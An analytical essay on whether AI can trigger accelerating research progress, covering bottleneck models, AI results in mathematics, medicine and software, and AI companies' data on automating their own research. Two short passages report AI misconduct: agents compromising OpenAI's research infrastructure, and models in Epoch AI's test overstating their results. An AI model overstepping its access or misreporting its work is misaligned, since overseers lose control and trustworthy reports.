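Knowing how much past progress in algorithms came from additional hardware rather than additional labor would also help show whether hardware limits research. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that each year a leading company's effective research labor grows about 1.6-fold and its hardware fourfold, while its algorithms become three to four times as good. If the hardware produced most of that improvement, adding many AI researchers without adding hardware would contribute little.

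### When people must still do some of the tasks

AI may also be unable to do some of the thinking that research requires. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the research tasks, and σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another.

Suppose that AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and has unlimited computing power for them. The human staff can then concentrate on the remaining 10 percent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human work as before. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and total effort rises tenfold, like the speed of the 100-day project with infinitely fast AI. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses as a baseline, abundant AI work partly makes up for scarce human work, and total effort can rise at most about 370-fold.

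The ceiling is (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)), where s is the share of tasks left to people. Automating 99 percent of tasks instead of 90 percent raises the ceiling from 10 to 100 if σ is 0, and from about 370 to about 130,000 if σ is 0.61.

Research effort gets near these ceilings only with an enormous amount of AI labor. With 90 percent of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, research effort would rise about 68-fold if AI supplied 100 times as much labor as the human staff, and about 200-fold if it supplied 1,000 times as much.

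This is why an explosion in the model requires AI to become more efficient, which makes its labor cheaper, as well as more capable, meaning that it can do a larger share of tasks. A fixed stock of computers that can do the work of 1,000 researchers can still do the work of only 1,000 after AI learns another task.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the ceiling is rising by combining METR's time horizon with the lengths of METR's tasks. The calculation implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to additional computing power, which would stop contributing growth if hardware were fixed. The resulting returns ratio for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

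Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

- **Both ratios were above 1** in 49 percent of the draws.
- **Only the capability ratio was above 1** in 37 percent, so AI learned new tasks fast enough but did not become cheaper to run fast enough.
- **Only the efficiency ratio was above 1** in 7 percent.
- **Neither was above 1** in the other 7 percent.

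Running cost was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Tadepalli does not offer it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes acceleration look too easy, so it can't be used to determine whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would stop the process. The model may also make acceleration look too hard by understating what very able AI could achieve, because it counts better-than-human judgment only as a saving on tasks that AI can already do.

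The capability estimate also treats length as the only thing that makes a task difficult for AI. People might still have to do short tasks that need good judgment, such as choosing between two research directions, long after AI can do programming that would take a person a month.

### The case for weak links

Many economists expect the tasks that remain unautomated to slow progress for decades, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. Their estimates depend on σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. If AI did all of that work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by only about 2 percent with σ at 0.5. If AI did a third of all the work in the economy infinitely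 well, output would rise by less than 20 percent with σ at 0.3, their preferred value.

Their historical evidence supports this. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. However, they relied on ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and call this measurement "heroic".

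Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers are extremely fast at inverting matrices, a common step in statistics, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how weak links would affect a single field. His model takes into account what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. In his main example, σ is 0.5, and a third of research spending goes to machines of all kinds. The table shows how much faster research could go on the same budget if AI became infinitely productive at various tasks.

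| Tasks at which productivity becomes infinite | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Everything machines do now and a quarter of what people do | 4 times |
| Everything machines do now and 90 percent of what people do | 225 times |

These ceilings are higher than they would be if the supply of other inputs were fixed, because the research team can spend the money it saves on whatever is still scarce. But a tenfold speed-up still requires AI to take over about half of the tasks that people now do, however good it is at the tasks it performs. Automating more than half greatly reduces how good AI has to be. If it takes over 80 percent of the human tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now for the same speed-up.

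Some evidence supports the value of 0.5. Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found that research tasks were complements in all of them, with a σ of about 0.5 in the typical field. But that study compared teams of different people and did not examine what happens when machines take over part of the work.

He also argues from experience that a huge gain on a few tasks is not enough to speed up research by a similar amount. His computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much. Telescopes and microscopes are almost infinitely better than the naked eye, but they did not make science infinitely fast. These examples are good evidence for his claim. They are weaker evidence about AI that could take over most tasks, because people using telescopes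 still had to choose what to look at.

### Can automation outrun the weak links?

A task remains a bottleneck only as long as people have to do it. If AI's time horizon doubled three times, and each doubling automated 60 percent of the remaining human work, the share left to people would fall from 10 percent to 4, then to 1.6, then to about 0.6. Each doubling would raise the ceiling on research effort about tenfold with σ at 0.61, and 2.5-fold even with σ at 0.

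Davidson and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model of the economy, where bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

Even in weak-links models such as Jones and Tonetti's, growth explodes once machines take over the last essential task. These models differ from the optimists' forecasts mainly in when that happens. If machines across the economy improve only as fast as they have in American business generally, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the current trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, annual growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes explode before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

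Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between the two camps to this view of production bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the framework but expects automation sooner. It cites 13 percent growth by 2040 as the fastest case Charles Jones considers, and predicts at least 30 percent.

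Even a small group of tasks that AI can never do would limit growth. If 5 percent of tasks in the economy always needed people and machines did the rest infinitely well, output would rise about 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. After that, it could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining 5 percent. We can't tell from past growth whether such tasks exist. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, the economy follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or leave 3 percent to people.

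For research, the argument therefore depends on what the last few tasks are. Better AI should eventually take over intellectual tasks, such as choosing a hypothesis or noticing that a result is wrong, but automating the researchers doesn't remove the need to wait for something to happen in the physical world.

### Waiting for results

In the models so far, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress as long as nothing else is scarce. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over, with each round depending on the results of the last.

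Better tools can shorten the sequence. With an accurate simulation of the production line, for example, engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and adds their rate of improvement to the things that decide whether progress accelerates. Assuming that r is above 1, there are three possibilities:

1. If the tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, they make no difference to the usual result, and progress accelerates.
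2. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
3. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

AI research has a limit like the robot factory's, because many of the calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company do more runs at once, but finishing each run sooner takes faster chips or other new technology. The generation time can't be shorter than the time these successive calculations take. A company also can't skip the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

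Large teams also have to divide up their work. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their notes instantly. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from this. But copies of one model tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

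Hardly anyone has studied how fast these limits are receding. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point.

### Why the limits differ between fields

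In pure mathematics, thinking is nearly all of the work, and a researcher can check a proof without building anything. Benjamin Jones expects that extremely able AI could speed up such a field enormously. Software design is similar. He expects smaller gains in particle physics and drug development because they depend much more on experiments. A new accelerator takes years to build however quickly physicists can analyze its results, and new drugs must go through clinical trials.

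Access to data can slow research even in a field without laboratories. An economist who wants to use confidential American government records has to propose the project, get approval from the Census Bureau, work through a special data center, and pass another review before releasing the results. AI could write the proposal and the code in minutes, but the project would still need the Bureau's approval.

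AI research falls between mathematics and physics. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but the largest experiments need a lot of expensive hardware. In a July 2026 note, researchers at METR listed shortages of data, experiments, and computing power for training and running AI as possible reasons an acceleration might fade. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

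### How many experiments does a smarter researcher need?

Better judgment can replace some experiments, because a good researcher tries fewer bad ideas. Suppose one idea in 20 works, so a team runs an average of 20 experiments for each success. A researcher who is twice as good at picking ideas needs only ten. One with perfect judgment needs a single experiment to confirm the result, so better choices alone can make the team's experiments at most 20 times as productive. If only one idea in 1,000 worked, the limit would be 1,000 times. Good judgment can therefore help most in fields where nearly all ideas fail.

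A smarter researcher may also learn more from each experiment. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers could predict the behavior of a leading AI model from experiments a thousandth of its size, they could run 1,000 times as many experiments with the same computers. But a fixed advantage like this is a one-time gain. If σ is below 1, a shortage of large experiments will still limit progress eventually, unless AI keeps getting better at learning from small ones. That may be difficult in AI research. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable innovations save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones.

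Occasionally a good enough prediction makes a whole class of experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, can often replace laboratory work that used to take months or years. It learned to do this from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had already worked out. Where nobody has collected such data, even a very intelligent system may have to start by running the experiments. Predicting a protein's structure is also only one step in designing a drug, so Benjamin Jones counts AlphaFold as another case in which a radical improvement at one task did not speed up work on the wider problem very much.

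## Have mathematics, medicine and software sped up as AI became good at them?

If greater ability speeds up a field, fields where AI has become strong should now be moving faster. Mathematics, medicine and software are good tests because they differ so much in how long it takes to find out whether an idea works.

A field can speed up in different ways. Imagine one that produced 10 results a month before AI arrived:

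| Pattern | Results in each of the next five months |
|---|---|
| One-time jump | 100, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Steadily faster rate | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| Rising rate | 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 |

A one-time jump happens when a new tool solves all the old problems that were just out of reach, and then none of them are left. After a month, this looks like the most impressive of the three patterns, so early figures can mislead. Progress is still accelerating only if its rate keeps rising, and that acceleration sustains itself only if the field's own results make AI more capable.

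### From a divisibility puzzle to the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind a huge number of unsolved problems. On January 4, 2026, a Cambridge undergraduate and a friend who had left college used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one about divisibility, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). At Christmas they had announced a solution to another, only to learn that Erdős had published one himself in 1977. Much more famous problems fell over the following months:

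| Date in 2026 | What AI found, alone or with people |
|---|---|
| May 20 | A counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about points spaced evenly on a plane |
| July 19 | A counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture |
| September 8 | A proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time |
| October 26 | A proof of the local smoothing conjecture |
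| November 20 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| November 24 | The exact exponent of matrix multiplication, and a long-sought algorithm for linear programming |

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on October 18 and the next day translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

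*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed.

Linear programming is a way to find the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given fleet of trucks. Mathematicians had wanted an efficient algorithm for it whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who studies such algorithms, described this as one of the two big open problems in optimization. OpenAI's AI solved both, and the company released the solutions on the same day.

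OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort on September 1 and announced the proof a week later. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over unpublished research by outside mathematicians. If the proof drew on that research, the work behind it took longer than a week.

### Solved out of how many?

The nearest thing to a count over time comes from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which tracks Erdős's problems. From January 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved on the site, or about 5.5 a month. *AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) put the number solved with AI's help at around 50 by late March 2026. If nearly all of those were solved after the new year, AI was helping to solve about 17 a month, three times the earlier monthly total.

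Even this comparison is unreliable. Some of the 111 were old solutions that someone had rediscovered. Bloom also added a comment section in August 2025, which drew keen amateurs, so more people were working on the problems as AI improved.

Counts of successes also leave out the failures. Tao has complained that companies announce the one and not the other, which Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call "a numerator without a denominator". A few groups have given both numbers:

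| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |

The share of problems solved rises from row to row, but the problems also differ. In May, DeepMind's team used only problems already written in formal logic. Adamczewski and Bloom chose interesting and difficult problems, and the four other AI models they tested solved none of them.

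On October 6, OpenAI published the largest release, with results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of these were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. The 372 results make up 9 percent of the problems OpenAI tried, while an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45 percent. The lower rate probably reflects a different choice of problems, since the model surely hadn't become worse at mathematics.

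Cost per solution may be a better measure of progress than the success rate. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each published result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 for every problem it fully solved. GPT-6 Astra had a budget of $300 per problem in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, so its two solutions cost at most about $10,000 each. These figures are too rough to show a trend, but if successive models attempted the same problems, a falling cost per solution would be clear evidence of progress.

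Other tallies give little indication of the size of each advance. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds up how long each problem had been open and gets a total of 26,000 years for problems resolved, or possibly resolved, within nineteen months. This total gives a neglected question from 1950 as much weight as a famous one. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks the fastest known algorithms, lists many records broken on October 6. One is for multiplying whole numbers, where the number of steps used to grow as n log n for n-digit numbers. The new method lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 minus about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Ignoring constant factors, that would save less than one step in 10⁵⁴ even for numbers with as many digits as the observable universe has atoms.

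Throughout 2026, newer AI models kept solving mathematics problems that were harder and more famous than those their predecessors had solved, which is hard to explain as one improvement clearing a backlog of old problems. OpenAI's October release, taken alone, does look like a one-time jump. The company gave its AI one collection of old problems and published everything that worked, so the results measure the size of a backlog rather than a monthly rate. However, AI companies also put more effort into mathematics as the year went on, and less than a year of uneven records can't show whether the rate will keep rising.

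A fixed list of problems would help show whether AI is solving them at a rising rate. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) provides one, ranked by language models in order of importance. As of October 6, 238 of the problems were simply open, and mathematicians or AI had solved special cases of another 243. Researchers could give this list to each new model with the same budget. If the next model solved only a handful, October's solutions would look like a cleared backlog. If each model solved more than the last, even though the easiest problems had already been solved, the rate would be rising.

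### When a measure runs out

Progress on one famous mathematical problem, finding faster ways to multiply matrices, went from slow to very fast and has now nearly stopped. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 mathematicians had lowered the exponent to 2.371. The gains since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain", according to the computer scientist François Le Gall, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

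In late September 2026, OpenAI's AI brought the exponent below 2.258 for matrices of complex numbers. On October 2 it reached 2.25, or 9/4, and several outside mathematicians soon found their own proofs of that result. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat 9/4. Most researchers had expected the true answer to be 2, which is a lower bound because the result alone contains n² numbers.

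Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines how the proof works. The proof assumes that there is a method of multiplying matrices with an exponent below 9/4. One could then use this method to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. A separate proof shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the method can't exist.

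For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, n³ is a trillion. The 2024 exponent gives about 3 billion, and the new one gives 1 billion. These numbers leave out constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice. By this measure, people cut the work about 330-fold over 55 years, and AI cut what remained by a factor of three within weeks. Under the lower bound, any method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions at this size.

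Measured by the exponent, progress accelerated sharply in early October, and there will be none from December onwards. This is because the exponent has reached its minimum, not because the AI became less able. Researchers can still look for methods that run faster on real computers, which is a different measure, and Maier says that the new result won't change practical computing. A field can keep advancing after one of its measures has stopped improving, but a forecast that extends the curve for a single measure may be badly wrong in either direction.

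### Are more solved problems the same as progress?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026) was one of them and invited others to add their names. Within a week, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures.

The declaration describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. Its signers fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" in which new ideas might have grown. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that they also say the culture of mathematics is at risk. If they are right, the number of solved problems could rise without any improvement in conceptual understanding.

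Counting solved problems leaves out what people learn by trying to solve them. Gowers (2026) gives a good example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. When he later met the same idea at school, he understood it far better than he otherwise would have. If a machine had given him the proof, he would have missed what he learned from the failed attempt.

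Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, refused to sign. He says mathematicians differ in whether they seek understanding mainly to solve problems or solve problems mainly to gain understanding. He thinks the field has benefited from having both kinds, and he didn't want to tell those who, like him, care mainly about solving problems that they had the wrong temperament. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the meaning of "understanding" has changed before. For example, mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although the proof runs to thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it.

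Part of this dispute is about what mathematics is for, which data can't settle. But whether people understand AI's proofs also affects the pace of later work. Aaronson (2026) says in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical uses for any of the October results. He has no doubt that some would appear if human mathematicians absorbed the new ideas in all 372 papers, though people may leave that job to AI as well.

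So far, people have kept up with some results and missed others. Within days of the unit distance counterexample, mathematicians were using related techniques on other important problems, and Bloom and three colleagues disproved a version of another old Erdős conjecture. Less than four weeks after OpenAI's October matrix paper, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka followed it with *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (2026), which includes an explicit algorithm.

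People can miss important results in AI-written proofs. The November matrix paper contained a second major result that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, a new lower limit on the size of circuits that check a list for repeats. Two outside mathematicians spotted it when they read the proof, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). Bloom also receives more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked, and he says no human will ever read them.

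The speed at which readers absorb new proofs could therefore become the next limit on progress in mathematics. To find out, researchers could measure how often and how soon later papers use ideas from AI's proofs. If the number of proofs rose much faster than the number that anyone builds on, most of the extra proofs would be adding little to the field. Readers' speed would matter much less if AI could pick out the useful ideas itself.

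### A protein in days, a drug in years

Clifford Sosin, quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that most of what matters is less orderly than mathematics. He says a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts, "but it doesn't produce new facts". The blog takes the more hopeful view that AI may find regularities too complicated for people to grasp, much as it learned to produce fluent language without a simple theory of how language works.

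In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins that bind to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in a disease. Designing proteins usually requires specialized biology software. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their target in laboratory tests, according to UA.News, and OpenAI found evidence of binding for all five targets it tried.

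At that rate, a laboratory has to test about nine designs to find one that binds, so even a perfect designer could make this stage at most about nine times as productive. Finding a design that binds is also only an early stage of developing a drug. Benjamin Jones explains that a cancer drug must disrupt the right process in the body strongly enough and with few side effects, and that researchers have to test it in cells, then animals, then people.

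The drug rentosertib shows how long the last part of drug development takes. Insilico Medicine used AI to find it as a treatment for lung scarring. On September 9, 2026, the company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. If so, such drugs have probably not yet increased the rate of drug approvals.

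Long trials delay new drugs, but they don't necessarily reduce the number approved each year. If companies started twice as many equally promising trials every year, annual approvals would also double several years later. Companies would need more money and more patients to run the extra trials. AI could avoid needing either by choosing better candidates. For example, if AI raised the share of drugs entering trials that win approval from one in ten to one in five, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, although each drug would take as long as before.

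Nobody knows yet whether AI improves a drug's odds of passing trials, and approvals will be a late signal, since rentosertib could not be approved before about 2029. Two other measures would be available sooner: the time from choosing a target to treating the first patient, and the share of AI-designed drugs that pass each phase compared with other drugs. A single improvement in that share would raise the number of approvals per year to a new, constant level. The number would keep rising only if each generation of AI chose better than the last, and even then it would level off as the share approached 100 percent, unless companies also ran more trials.

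### More code than software

Software should respond to AI much faster than medicine, because it has no clinical trials and programmers can test most of their work within minutes. By some measures it has. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed stayed the same, which suggests that the developers hadn't become careless.

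But these developers knew what their employer was asking for, and they could easily have submitted twice as many changes by making each one smaller. The reversal figures can't rule this out, because nobody needs to undo a harmless change that achieves very little. The study shows that AI can greatly increase the amount of code a company produces, but it is much weaker evidence of how much the company's products improved.

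Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't keep pace with coding activity either, so the gain appears smaller in measures closer to what people use.

Amdahl's law shows how the first two figures could both be true. If writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, releases rise by 30 percent. With the other 64 percent unchanged, even instant coding would raise them by only 56 percent. The true share may be different, since the 2.8 comes from a 180 percent rise in activity, which is the top of the range and not quite the same as a rise in speed. But the gap between the two figures is about what one would expect if people still had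 to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks.

Downloads are probably also limited by how much time people have to try new programs. A hundred new note-taking apps may mostly compete for the same users. Making all the remaining work faster would not remove this limit, although better software could still replace worse software.

If the 30 percent gain lasts, it is consistent with a higher but constant rate of progress. It could also be a one-time jump if developers used AI to finish projects that had been waiting for years. The rate would keep rising only if later, better AI tools kept adding to the gain by taking over reviewing and planning as well as coding. Researchers could test for this by repeating the comparison with each new generation of tools and counting only the releases that people still use a year later.

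## Is AI research itself speeding up?

AI can make AI research faster without making it keep accelerating. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build each new model, and AI tools then permanently double its pace. Every model after that takes six months. The feedback loop gets stronger only if each new model helps the company more than the last one did, in which case the next models might take six months, then four, then three.

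*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls one turn of such a loop "recursive gain", meaning that an AI helps to build the next one, which then needs less effort to achieve another gain of similar size. Rising test scores are not enough to show this because, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out, AI agents can get better at their tasks without getting better at producing further improvements.

### What the companies have disclosed

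In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. An October securities filing put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90 percent for September, according to Infobae. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August.

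OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its research staff use AI agents. It counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday, and values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

| Company | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
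| Anthropic | Daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter) |
| Anthropic | Research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August) |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily use of agents | "Modest" (January 2026) | Over $600 (mid-August) |

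OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In July, it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled a smaller model Luna's post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. The Decoder reported that Sol's instructions were fairly vague.

People still direct much of the work. Over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to intervene at least once, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

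### Why a share of the work is not a speed

Anthropic says that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The next quarter's figure was more than five times as high, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's models began improving five times as fast.

Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the company did not gain four years of progress on its models.

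The share of work that AI leads is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether total output has grown. A laboratory that completes 100 projects a month would still complete 100 if Claude took over 26 of them. If people kept leading 100 projects and Claude led 35 more, output would rise by 35 percent. Claude's share would be about 26 percent in both cases. Anthropic's estimate also relies on ratings by its own models, and the share doesn't measure how much each project mattered.

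OpenAI's agent-workdays measure effort, so an agent that fails for eight hours counts as much as one that succeeds. Spending can also jump for reasons unrelated to the value of the work. Willison (2026) noticed that the median researcher's spending stayed around $150 a day from June into July and then rose steeply to about $600. His best guess was that employees had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

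Anthropic also polled 130 of its research employees in March. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since people often overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic's estimate for research as a whole is lower still. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. This is compatible with a huge increase in code, because by Amdahl's law, even if engineers really wrote code eight times as fast, research would be less than twice as fast overall as long as coding had been less than 57 percent of the work.

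Part of the remaining work is checking. Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. AI is starting to relieve it. The company found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. At OpenAI, researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

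Agents can also cause delays. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, then restricted how researchers could run such experiments.

### Tests with a score to improve

Tests of research skill avoid some of these problems because they give AI and people the same work. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training.

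Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, then had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the person's choice 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. The models have clearly improved, but the 64 percent doesn't mean they usually have better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

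*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with outside experts on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The person or model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing.

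Twenty-four experts attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard. To do equally well, experts needed on average 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model could match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

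By this measure, the best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. But the scores they reached after using the whole computing budget doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

Both trends can be true of the same experiments. If a score rises by one point each time computing doubles, a researcher who uses computing twice as efficiently scores only one point higher on the same budget. Efficiency matters a great deal if chips are scarce, because doubling it is like having twice as many hours on the same chip. The slower rise in scores suggests that each further improvement is harder to find, which is the effect that β represents in the research equation.

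### Tests that ask for something new

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method.

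In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less guidance. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

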